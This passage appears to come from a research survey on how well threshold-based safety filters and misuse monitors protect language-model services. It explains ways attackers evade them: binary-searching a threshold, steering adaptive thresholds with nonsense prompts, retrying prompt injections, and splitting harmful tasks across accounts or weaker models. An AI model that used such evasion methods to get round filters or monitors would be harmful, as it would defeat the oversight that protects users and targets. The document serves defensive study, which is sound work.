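The operator will notice the drift toward code, since alarms nearly double and users complain. The operator is unlikely to notice the reworded attacks, because they reduce the alarms by only 16, while the daily number of false alarms varies by chance by about 22 in either direction. With fewer alarms, the filter appears to be working slightly better than before. The conformal guarantee still holds on that day, because it concerns benign prompts, which haven't changed.

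An operator can test for innocent drift by collecting 1,000 fresh benign prompts and counting how many the filter blocks. If it blocks 100 when the target was 50, the calibration is out of date. Finding the missed attacks is much harder. In the third row, 18 attacks are among the roughly 9,500 prompts that passed, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those prompts would see about two attacks and would still have to recognize them.

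Attackers can also exploit the differences that cause drift in ordinary traffic. For example, Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejected most requests in Finnish but almost none in Chinese. An attacker who compares languages would write in Chinese. If Finnish users complain, the operator may also relax the threshold for everyone.

### Why a likely input can still be unusual

Experiments on images showed that likelihood scores can fail badly on new kinds of input. The filter blocks unfamiliar data only if the model gives that data a low likelihood, and a model trained on ordinary data may not do so.

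In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that calculates the probability density of a picture, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then tested it on pictures of house numbers, which it had never seen. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the picture, so a lower figure means a more likely picture. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so by this measure the typical house number was around 2 to the power of 3,300 times as likely as the typical photograph.

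Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and two other kinds of model also failed on these pairs of datasets. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign photographs a higher likelihood. For a simplified version of Glow, they explained the gap by the mean and variance of the pixel values in each dataset and the shape of the model's density. With the model trained on photographs, a filter that blocked low-likelihood pictures would have let nearly all the house numbers through.

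A biased coin shows how something can be likely and unusual at once. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the single likeliest sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Yet this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there is only one such sequence and there are trillions with about 90 heads. Around 94 percent of attempts give between 85 and 95 heads. The sequences that actually turn up make up the typical set, and what they have in common is an average surprise close to the entropy *H*:

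$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i)-H\right|\le\epsilon$$

This coin has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. The all-heads sequence has only 0.15 bits per toss, so it falls outside the typical set because it is too predictable. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a language model's most likely text is also not typical unless the model's entropy is extremely low. A prompt that repeats one word a thousand times has very low perplexity, though few people would send it.

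In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this into a test with two thresholds, which rejects inputs that are too unlikely or too likely. They averaged over batches of pictures to reduce chance variation. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of batches of two house-number pictures and 100 percent of batches of ten, compared with 1 percent of ordinary batches. But it failed whenever the new data's average likelihood matched that of the training data. For a model trained on faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR photographs overlapped so closely with those of faces that no threshold could separate them. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) acknowledges that some researchers doubt that typicality explains the original failure.

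An attacker can produce such an overlap on purpose. If the defense uses two thresholds, the attacker has to bring the score into a range instead of below a limit, which may take more attempts but needs no new method. The batches don't help much either, because a chatbot filter has to judge each prompt as it arrives.

The image results don't fully carry over to text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of statements was strongly correlated with how often their word sequences occurred in the model's training data. For plain statements, low perplexity is therefore a fair sign of familiar wording, but familiar wording is not evidence of good intent. The best test for attacks would compare how probable a prompt is among attacks with how probable it is among benign prompts. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) makes this point about detectors of machine-written text, where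 a perplexity score approximates only one of the two probabilities and so wrongly flags fluent, formal writing by people. In a security filter, the missing probability depends on the distribution of attacks, which the attacker controls.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Trust The Typical*. Their filter learns only from about 40,000 safe English prompts. Three models convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the filter flags prompts that lie far from the safe ones. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of a collection of offensive tweets, it wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of safe prompts, compared with 75.2 percent for the best specialized safety model. They also report that the filter transfers to code and to more than 14 languages without retraining.

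If that holds in use, it would solve much of the problem of innocent drift. However, in each test the harmful examples came from the benchmark and the safe ones from the filter's own kind of data. A filter could score well on tweets just by detecting that they don't look like instructions to a chatbot, and it would then block harmless tweets too. Ganguly and colleagues did find fewer wrongful refusals on a separate set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which partly answers this worry. They also write that attacks are out of distribution by definition, because attacks must deviate from natural language. The fluent jailbreaks described earlier contradict that premise. The adversarial prompts in their tests also came from fixed collections.

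### Correcting for a known or limited change

If the operator knows how the traffic has changed, there is a simple repair. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that conformal calibration can still work if every calibration example gets a weight

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where *p*(*x*) is its probability in the old traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the new.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration prompts are prose and 100 are code, and the threshold blocks 4 percent of the prose and 14 percent of the code. The overall false-positive rate is 5 percent. If code grows to half of the traffic, the rate becomes 9 percent. To correct for this, the engineer gives each prose prompt a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each code prompt a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, then raises the threshold until the prompts above it carry 5 percent of the total weight. (The exact method also includes the weight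 of the new prompt.) The result is less precise because the 100 code prompts now carry half of the total weight. The 1,000 weighted prompts give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones.

The method needs the ratio *q*/*p*, which an operator can estimate for innocent drift by comparing old and new traffic. The calibration set must also cover every kind of benign prompt that appears later. If it has no Finnish prompts, the ratio for Finnish is infinite, and no weight can make up for the missing examples. Even when reweighting succeeds, it restores only the false-positive rate. Raising the threshold for programmers also lets more attacks through.

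Other conformal methods assume that an attacker can alter an input only within fixed bounds, and build the worst case into the threshold. For example, if 95 percent of known attacks score above 60, and no allowed change can lower a score by more than 25, a threshold of 35 still catches 95 percent of the altered attacks. But the filter then also blocks every benign prompt that scores between 35 and 60. For images, the bound can be a limit on how much each pixel may change, but prompts have no comparable limit.

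### Thresholds that follow the traffic

An operator who can't predict the drift can let the threshold follow it. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method of this kind in 2021. In a simple version, the system moves the threshold τ a little after each benign prompt:

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the filter blocked prompt *t* and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the step size. With η at 1 and α at 0.05, each blocked prompt raises the threshold by 0.95, and each prompt that passes lowers it by 0.05. These changes cancel out when the filter blocks one prompt in 20.

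Adding up the steps over *T* prompts gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha=\frac{\tau_{T+1}-\tau_1}{\eta T}$$

If scores run from 0 to 100, the threshold stays in or near that range. When it is above 100, the filter blocks nothing and the threshold falls. When it is below 0, the filter blocks everything and the threshold rises. The right-hand side is therefore at most about 101/*T*, so after 10,000 prompts the actual false-positive rate is within about one percentage point of 5 percent. This holds for any sequence of benign prompts, exchangeable or not.

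The system has to know which prompts were benign. If it treats all traffic as benign, an attacker can steer the threshold. Suppose the rule aims to block 5 percent of prompts, and a threshold of 50 blocks 5 percent of ordinary users' prompts, while a threshold of 70 blocks only 1 percent. An attacker who sends 22 strings of high-scoring nonsense, with no other traffic in between, pushes the threshold from 50 to above 70, and an attack that scores 65 then gets through. The attacker can hold the threshold there by making about 4 percent of all traffic nonsense, because the blocked nonsense and the 1 percent of users' prompts that are still blocked add up to the 5 percent target.

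An attacker can also lower the threshold by sending bland prompts that are never blocked. If these make up half of the traffic, the rule must block 10 percent of everyone else's prompts to reach its overall 5 percent.

Having people check the prompts before each update would prevent some of this, though it would add work and delay. But the nonsense strings are harmless in themselves, so a reviewer who only checks whether a prompt is dangerous would label them benign, and the threshold would still rise.

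### Rejecting arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds even when an attacker with full knowledge of the system chooses the test inputs. These inputs can differ from the training data by any amount.

The system first trains a classifier *h* on *n* labeled examples. The attacker then sees everything and submits *n* inputs, some of which may be unmodified ordinary inputs. The system decides which inputs to reject only after it receives the whole batch. It must wait because any rule fixed in advance makes some errors, and an attacker who finds one can repeat it as often as they like.

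Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker took one picture that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain when unsure, had an error rate of 0.02 percent on ordinary letters and 77 percent on the adversarial test data. It rejected 24 percent of the adversarial data, only slightly more than the 21 percent it rejected of the ordinary data. A simple version of the batch method trained a second classifier to tell test pictures from training pictures, then rejected the test pictures it could distinguish. This kept both errors and needless rejections low.

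The full algorithm, Rejectron, searches for another classifier that agrees with *h* on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with *h* on more than a fraction ε of the batch.

The proof that few errors remain assumes that the correct rule *f* is among the classifiers the algorithm can consider. Since *f* is correct, it agrees with *h* on the training examples. If *h* were wrong on accepted inputs making up more than a share ε of the batch, *f* would disagree with it on all of those inputs, and the algorithm would have found *f* and continued. So once the algorithm stops, such errors make up at most ε of the batch. It also rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary inputs come from the same source as the training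 examples.

With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of accepted errors and the share of rejected ordinary inputs are at most

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available classifiers are. It is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. For *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, ε is about 6 percent. For *d* = 1,000,000, which is modest for a neural network, the same ε would take about 20 billion labeled examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the square root in general, so halving the error takes roughly four times as much data.

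The guarantee limits rejections only for inputs from the original source. If honest users drift toward code, the system may reject all of the code. The rejection rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new traffic, so a distance of 0.3 allows an increase of up to 30 percentage points. The proof also assumes a fixed correct rule that the classifiers can represent, which is doubtful for harmful prompts because people disagree about which prompts count as harmful. If the best available classifier is wrong 1 percent of the time, no method can guarantee that errors and needless rejections both stay below about 3.5 percent.

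A chatbot can't wait to collect 100,000 prompts before it answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the operator of a system that must answer at once could run the check daily and inspect what it flags. That would expose an attack repeated thousands of times, but only after the system had answered the first copies. Even if the chatbot could wait, an attacker may need only one wrong decision, and an ε of 6 percent allows 6,000 in a batch of 100,000.

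## Attacks spread over many requests

A filter's true-positive rate measures how often it catches attacks that each arrive once, complete, in a single prompt. The rate doesn't apply if the attacker tries again after a refusal or splits a task into requests that are harmless on their own.

### What a refusal tells the attacker

With a fixed threshold, the same prompt gets the same result every time, so an attacker can rely on each result. Suppose scores run from 0 to 2,000 and the attacker can compute them but doesn't know the threshold. If a harmless string that scores 1,000 gets through and one that scores 1,500 is blocked, the threshold is between 1,000 and 1,500. Each result halves the range, and after eleven the attacker knows the threshold to within one point. An attacker who can't compute scores learns less from each result, but can still keep the wordings that pass and vary those.

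Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much repeated attempts add to attack success. One language model plays an office assistant, such as a code reviewer or an email analyst, and another writes text that the assistant must read. The attack succeeds if the assistant's output breaks a rule of the task, for example by approving vulnerable code. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and keeps a history of all of them, while the assistant starts each round with no memory. Three models played both roles in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. The table gives attack success in percent.

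| Model under attack | First round only | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 16.8 |

Attack success was still rising at round 15. These assistants had no threshold for declining and relied on their own judgment. The attacker also saw their full replies and the benchmark's scoring, which reveal more than a filter's decision to allow or block. The designers had revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which probably accounts for some of the growth.

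A smaller experiment on three scenarios is better evidence that attackers learn. Both groups of attackers had 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't see them succeeded in none. If retries helped only by giving attackers more chances, the two groups should have done about equally well.

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested larger budgets on 61 prompt injection tasks from AgentDojo, using a version of Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search. PIGuard is the trained filter described earlier. PromptArmor has a language model remove injected instructions, and MELON makes extra model calls to check for an injection. AttriGuard, their own defense, reruns the agent on a version of the outside text with its commands weakened, and blocks any action the agent no longer takes. The table gives attack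 success in percent on Gemini 2.5.

| Defense | Fixed attack | 200 queries | 500 queries | Median queries per success, 200-query budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 5 | 52 | 57 | 4.5 |
| PromptArmor | 0 | 30 | 31 | 21.5 |
| MELON | 0 | 82 | 90 | 10.5 |
| AttriGuard | 0 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |

Most of the attacks that succeeded did so early. Across all four defenses, the extra 300 queries per task added only nine successes. Half of the successful attacks on PIGuard needed no more than four queries, so a limit of 20 attempts would not have stopped at least half of them. The same limit would have stopped about half of the successful attacks on PromptArmor.

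The search also had access to each defense's internal signals, such as which actions it had blocked. A real attacker who plants instructions in an email often can't see whether they worked, and in that case learns little from retrying. AttriGuard's own designers ran the test that produced its low figure, so that figure calls for the same caution as MTK's.

### Making retries less useful

An operator can make the threshold harder to measure by drawing a new one for every request, but this helps attackers who retry. Suppose the threshold, previously fixed at 50, now falls anywhere between 40 and 60 with equal probability. An attack that scores 55, which always used to fail, now passes one time in four, and an attacker who sends it eight times has a 90 percent chance of getting it through at least once. A harmless prompt that scores 45, which always used to pass, now fails one time in four.

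The operator could avoid this by drawing the threshold once per prompt, so that repeating a prompt always gets the same answer. The attacker would then change a word to get a new draw. Drawing the threshold once per account works only if the attacker can't easily open another account.

Rate limits directly restrict the number of attempts. Suppose a service suspends an account for the rest of the day after five blocked prompts, and its filter has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A heavy user who sends 200 harmless prompts a day will have two blocked on average, and will be suspended about one day in twenty. An attacker who fails 20 times before succeeding needs about four accounts.

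Permanent bans are harder on ordinary users, because false alarms accumulate. At the same false-positive rate, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day reaches a fifth false alarm after about 25 days. The burden is also uneven. Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejected 69 percent of Finnish requests, and at that rate a user writing in Finnish would reach five blocks after about seven prompts. A person could review each case before a ban, but when attacks are rare, most cases will be false alarms.

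Both measures depend on how hard it is to open a new account. If an account requires a payment or an identity check, five attempts per account is a serious limit, though the requirement also keeps out customers who can't or won't meet it. If an account requires neither, the limit mainly adds work for the attacker.

### Harm that no single request contains

A decomposition attack needs no retries. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described an early version called "Mosaic Prompts". Its example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The program's individual functions have ordinary uses, so a user can request them in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. The attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, but may be able to get that from the model too.

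*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can use a second, weaker model to assemble the harmful result. Many malicious tasks have a difficult but harmless part, which the attacker gives to a strong model that refuses malicious requests, and an easy but malicious part, which goes to a weak model that doesn't refuse. In one experiment the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote sound code without being told about the flaw, and Llama 2 70B then added the flaw. Together they succeeded in 43 percent of 300 cases, while neither exceeded about 3 percent alone.

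Splitting the task between two calls to the same model gave no such improvement, so the gain came from combining models. The gain was smaller when the weak model could already do much of the job. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25 percent of the time alone and 31 percent with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged all these results, and no security expert checked them.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, gave decomposition attacks their name and proposed a way to measure them. A jailbreak either produces a forbidden output or doesn't, but an attacker who asks many innocent questions gains knowledge by degrees. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and recorded how much probability the attacker's model gave to the right answer before and after the attack. If these probabilities are $p_0$ and $p_1$, the leak is

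$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

A rise from 0.25 to 0.90 is a leak of 1.15, using natural logarithms. With Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, decomposition leaked 0.59 on average on the biology questions, compared with 0.28 for PAIR, an automated jailbreak. Decomposition also triggered the safety filters less often, about 0.03 times per attack compared with 0.13 for PAIR. It leaked more in all four comparisons, though one of the differences could easily have been chance.

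A better classifier of single requests can't solve this problem. If an attacker and an ordinary programmer send the same request, any score computed from its text is the same for both, and a threshold must block both or neither. Even a classifier that classifies every request correctly has this limit, because each request is permissible by itself and the harm depends on what one person does with several answers.

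### Withholding answers at random

Glukhov, Han and colleagues also proved what one defense would cost. The service returns the real answer with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise, where

$$t=\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{L},\,1\right)$$

*L* is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak, and ε is the most leakage the company will tolerate per answer. If combining the answers reveals nothing extra, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε.

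Suppose *L* is 1 and the company wants to keep the total leak over ten questions below 0.5. Then ε is 0.05, and the service has to withhold 95 percent of its answers. It withholds the same share from ordinary users who ask the same questions, so it keeps only 5 percent of its usefulness on those topics. The company also has to know the number of questions in advance, which it can't if the attacker spreads them over several accounts. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that any mechanism with such a guarantee limits what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the dangerous ones.

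### The ideal defender

The obvious remedy is to judge requests together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this could work if the attacker uses accounts that the service can't connect.

They consider a catalogue of forbidden tasks. The service refuses direct requests for these tasks, and the attacker's own model can't do any of them alone. But that model can split each task into several requests for different pieces of functionality, which they call operations. Each request is permissible, and other people request the same operations for legitimate reasons.

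The ideal defender has advantages no real monitor has. It sees every request ever sent, knows exactly which ones the service can link to the same user, has unlimited computing power, and can consult an oracle that identifies the operation each request would provide. The only thing it doesn't know is who combines the answers after they leave the service.

Suppose three accounts request operations A, B and C, which together complete a forbidden task. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one attacker who combines the answers on a private computer. The service's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on them makes the same decisions. Analyzing the text more deeply doesn't distinguish the two cases, because embeddings, model activations and suspicion scores are all computed from the same records.

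### The lowest attack success with one attempt

The ideal defender can still lower the success rate by blocking some requests from everybody. Sun and colleagues calculated the best possible tradeoff between stopping attacks and refusing honest users. For operation *i* of task *h*, let $c_{hi}$ be the number of benign requests for that operation. The attacker sends one more. The key assumption is that these $c_{hi}+1$ requests are indistinguishable in their roles, so each is equally likely to be the attacker's.

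If the defender blocks the attacker's request with some probability, it must then block each of the benign requests equally often. The cheapest way to stop a task is to refuse the operation with the fewest benign requests, $d_h=\min_i c_{hi}$. Let *D* be the sum of $d_h$ over all the tasks, and let *B* be the average number of benign requests that the defender blocks during one attack. The lowest success rate the defender can guarantee for every task is

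$$\mathrm{ASR}_1=\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

Suppose one task needs three operations with 10, 25 and 40 benign requests, and a second task's least requested operation has 30. Then *D* is 10 + 30 = 40. A defender willing to block five benign requests on average can reduce attack success only to 1 − 5/40, or 87.5 percent. The defender must block all 40 to stop every attack.

Stopping task *h* with probability *r* requires at least $d_h r$ benign blocks. To keep the attacker's success probability on every task at or below *q*, the defender must stop each task with probability at least 1 − *q*, which requires at least *D*(1 − *q*) benign blocks in total. Rearranging gives the formula.

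The best strategy reaches this limit with one secret coin toss per attack. With probability *B*/*D* the defender refuses the cheapest operation of every task, and otherwise it allows everything. Tossing a separate coin for each task would be worse against an attacker who needs only one task to succeed. If the defender stops each of two tasks half the time, at least one gets through 50 percent of the time with a shared coin and 75 percent of the time with separate coins.

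The formula is often easier to use with shares than with counts. It becomes 1 − *b*/*d*, where *b* is the share of benign requests blocked and *d* is the share the defender would have to block to stop every attack. With four equally popular operations per task, *d* is roughly 0.25, so blocking 1 percent of benign requests leaves attack success at 96 percent or higher.

### What retries change

When each user may try an operation up to *R* times, the limit becomes

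$$\mathrm{ASR}_R=\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{b}{d\,\bigl(R-(R-1)\,b\bigr)}\right\}$$

Here *b* is the share of all benign requests that are blocked, including retries. When *d* is 0.25 and *b* is 1 percent, the lowest possible attack success rate is 96 percent for one attempt and about 99.2 percent for five.

The increase comes from how the formula counts blocked attempts. To deny an operation, the defender must block all five attempts, and honest users retry too, so each of them adds five blocks to the total. A 1 percent limit on blocks therefore allows the defender to turn away only about 0.2 percent of users' projects. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts a project once, and only if all of its attempts fail. The formula's limit is then 1 − *f*/*d*, where *f* is the share of projects refused outright, and it doesn't depend on *R*. With *f* at 1 percent, this limit is 96 percent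 for any number of attempts.

Retries weaken a defender that blocks some wordings or accounts and lets others through, as every real filter does, but not one that refuses an operation consistently. Suppose a task needs four operations, and the attacker's best combination of wording and account gets each one past the filter half the time. The attacker collects all four about 6 percent of the time with one attempt at each, and 88 percent of the time with five attempts at each.

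The attacker can find that best combination from the allow or block decisions alone. To do this, Sun and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown success rates, which tries an option more often as the evidence for it improves. Across 3,072 simulated settings, the median success rate was 47.2 percent for an attacker who used one fixed approach and 99.4 percent for one who learned. An attacker who knew all the release probabilities in advance reached 99.8 percent. The defender doesn't learn anything comparable from its decisions, because a block doesn't reveal whether it stopped an attacker or a customer.

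The simulation assumes that the filter's behavior stays the same while the attacker learns, and that no attempt affects the next. Learning can also take many requests, which an operator might notice. In a related test, the attacker had 2,048 decisions to learn from before settling on an approach.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To test real policies, Sun and colleagues built 91 computer security programming tasks that need 365 operations in total, and ran them only in a sandbox. They also collected 11,393 benign requests for the same operations, keeping a request only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attack request. A policy was allowed to block at most 1 percent of these matched requests and at most 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic.

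The table shows results for tasks set aside for testing, with one attempt per request. The researchers had set the thresholds on other tasks.

| Policy | Attack success (%) | Matched benign requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 0 |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100 | 0 |
| TwinGate, which compares requests with earlier ones | 100 | 0 |
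| Clusters of similar requests, checked by a model | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary of related requests, checked by a model | 97.6 | 0.6 |
| Model given earlier requests and a list of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 |
| Neutral record of operations, checked by a model | 100 | 0 |
| Matching to known operations | 93.9 | 1.4 |
| Exact record of operations across all users | 0 | 22.3 |

All ten either failed to stop most attacks or exceeded the limit on matched requests. The last policy uses an exact list of which request provides which operation, which no real service has. It stops every attack by refusing any request that would complete a task, but requests from unrelated users often complete a task together, so it also refuses more than a fifth of honest requests. When the researchers kept the same list separately for each account, attack success returned to 100 percent because the attacker used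 a new account for every request.

Sun and colleagues checked that their benchmark could show when a defense works. In a setup that favored the defender, the policy of matching requests to known operations stopped every attack on the first attempt, but one retry raised attack success to 98.9 percent.

### What the limit depends on

The result depends mostly on the assumption that attack and benign requests are indistinguishable, and the researchers altered their data to make it hold. Their benign requests all began with the same 162 characters, left over from the way a model had generated them. Because of this shared text, the word-pattern classifier could separate the benign requests from the original attack requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9999. After the researchers deleted the text, the AUROC fell to 0.49. They also rotated which request served as the attacker's, so that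 no remaining quirk could identify it.

This is a fair model of an attacker who knows how ordinary people phrase such requests and copies their phrasing. It may be too pessimistic about careless or hurried attackers, whose requests could share a style, a topic or a time of day.

The limit also applies only if honest people want every operation the task needs. If one step has no legitimate use, the defender can block the attack by refusing that step, without refusing any honest requests. Some overlap between tasks also helps the defender. To stop all 91 tasks, the defender must refuse at least 17.5 percent of the matched requests when no two tasks share an operation, and at least 13.4 percent when four fifths of the operations are shared.

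The choice of denominator matters even more. The cap of 1 percent applies to people who ask for exactly the operations that attackers need, and they may be a tiny part of a service's traffic. In one of the researchers' simulations, these people sent 0.061 percent of all benign requests, so the exact record of operations would stop every attack while blocking about one benign request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues report this figure but reject it as a measure of the burden on benign users, because adding unrelated traffic lowers the share of requests any policy blocks without changing whom it refuses. Their objection holds for a security engineer who loses a quarter of the answers needed for work, but a company worried about catastrophic misuse might still accept the trade if it could build something close to the exact record.

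### When stable accounts make defense possible

The ideal defender does much better when accounts help distinguish honest users from attackers. If an operation's honest users keep returning through the same accounts and attack requests come from new ones, the defender can refuse the operation to new accounts and allow it to established ones. In Sun and colleagues' data, this stopped every one-attempt attack while refusing 0.8 percent of the matched benign requests. When every honest user also arrived through a new account, the same protection required refusing 17.5 percent.

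Between these extremes, attack success varies widely. The researchers assigned benign requests to accounts at random in 800 different ways and allowed the defender to block 1 percent of them. The median success rate was 80 percent, and nine in ten cases fell between 36 and 91 percent.

Retries also weaken the favorable case when every blocked retry counts toward the 1 percent. The lowest attack success rate rises from zero to 37 percent with two attempts and to 92 percent with sixteen. An attacker can also build a history by using accounts for ordinary work before the attack. A stricter rule for new accounts burdens only new customers, who have no history yet.

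Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defense needs evidence from outside the stream of requests, or a real cost for each new identity. They list, but did not test, payment, rate limits, reputation, verified credentials and restrictions on where people can use the answers.

### Monitors that see the whole history

Memory helps defend against attacks contained in one account or conversation. When Jain, Hartmann and Li repeated part of their experiment with assistants that remembered earlier rounds, attack success fell from 57 to 31 percent. It fell to 15 percent when the attacker had instructions adapted to a continuing conversation. But an attacker who can open a new session can avoid the memory.

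In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, including 582 in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Monitors that read the whole conversation separated these attacks from benign transcripts with an AUROC of about 0.95. They flagged about 94 percent of the attacks at a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent.

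The timing of the flags was much worse. The benchmark's harm window runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the step that carries out the user's goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag inside this window in only 33 to 50 percent of the attacks. Most of the other flags came before the window, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. On most of the models tested, these monitors also flagged 28 to 48 percent of conversations in which the agent had refused as soon as the harm began.

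These attacks were easier to detect than the ones Sun and colleagues studied. A monitor that saw only the current message already had an AUROC of 0.90, so the individual steps must have looked suspicious on their own. Pramod and colleagues state that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of robustness against an attacker who deliberately evades the monitor. A false-positive rate of 10 percent is also far above what a large service could accept.

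*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for monitoring across accounts. It cites an incident that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used the company's Claude Code agent against thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

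To reproduce the problem, Brown and colleagues had one model plan a cybersecurity task and give the steps, described as ordinary engineering work, to agents in different accounts. The planning model solved none of a set of hard tasks alone, but solved 37 to 40 percent with the agents' help. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

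Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all users. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The monitor caught distributed attacks about 30 percent earlier than standard monitors did and added almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic. Its advantage shrank as benign traffic grew.

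Brown and colleagues also had a team with full access to the monitor attack it for two months, and used the results to improve it. They found that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks as well, because attackers reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts. Retrying therefore leaves a trace that a filter checking single requests can't detect, even if each attempt comes from a new account. An attacker could reduce the trace by making the attempts less alike, but would have to abandon wordings that had nearly worked.

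One of Sun and colleagues' ten policies was an adaptation of this monitor, and it blocked nothing. This is weak evidence against the original monitor, because the adaptation's judge was a model of only 2 billion parameters that received at most 400 characters of each request. After the researchers removed the shared opening text, the judge gave the same score to nearly every request.

The two studies also used different benign traffic. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, so requests that served one hidden goal could stand out as a group. Sun and colleagues surrounded each attack request with honest requests for the same thing. Traffic on a real service falls between these two cases, depending on how many customers ask for the same operations as attackers and how often they return through the same accounts. A company could estimate both from its own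 logs, but public datasets of chatbot conversations don't reliably link accounts, and logs don't show who combines the answers afterwards.

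## What security claim a fixed threshold can support

An operator can call a fixed threshold secure only against a stated attacker, and researchers disagree about which attacker to assume. Some would test the defense against a person with limited computing time and no access to its parameters. Others would assume an expert who knows the design and can run a long search.

### The dispute over the attacker

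Jain and colleagues call robustness against a white-box attacker "only an aspirational goal". Companies keep their chatbots' parameters secret, so few attackers have white-box access. An attacker who did have the parameters could retrain the model to stop refusing and wouldn't need a jailbreak. Jain and colleagues therefore prefer tests in which the attacker lacks key parts of the defense, such as the filter's own parameters. They point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID also owe much of their security to secret parameters.

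Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defense's design and has a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how long it takes to break. They accept a defense that relies on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. A defense that a GPU cluster can break in a day doesn't meet that standard.

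The search attack on MELON suggests that keeping a defense secret may add little security. MELON depends on a hidden prompt that the attacker is assumed not to know. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without information about the defense, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it.

Under the rules set by Boreiko and colleagues, an attack counts as a jailbreak only if it works and every eight-token window has a perplexity below the threshold. The attacker sends a single message and can't alter the operator's instructions, and the researchers record how much computation the attack took. Their best argument is that common rules make results comparable. Image researchers made faster progress once they agreed on how far an attacker may change a picture, while papers on jailbreaks report different combinations of success rate, fluency, length and running time.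 Such rules are good for comparing attacks, but they can't show that a service is safe, because a real attacker can hold a long conversation and has to respect the perplexity limit only where a service enforces it.

### A chat service and an agent that reads web pages

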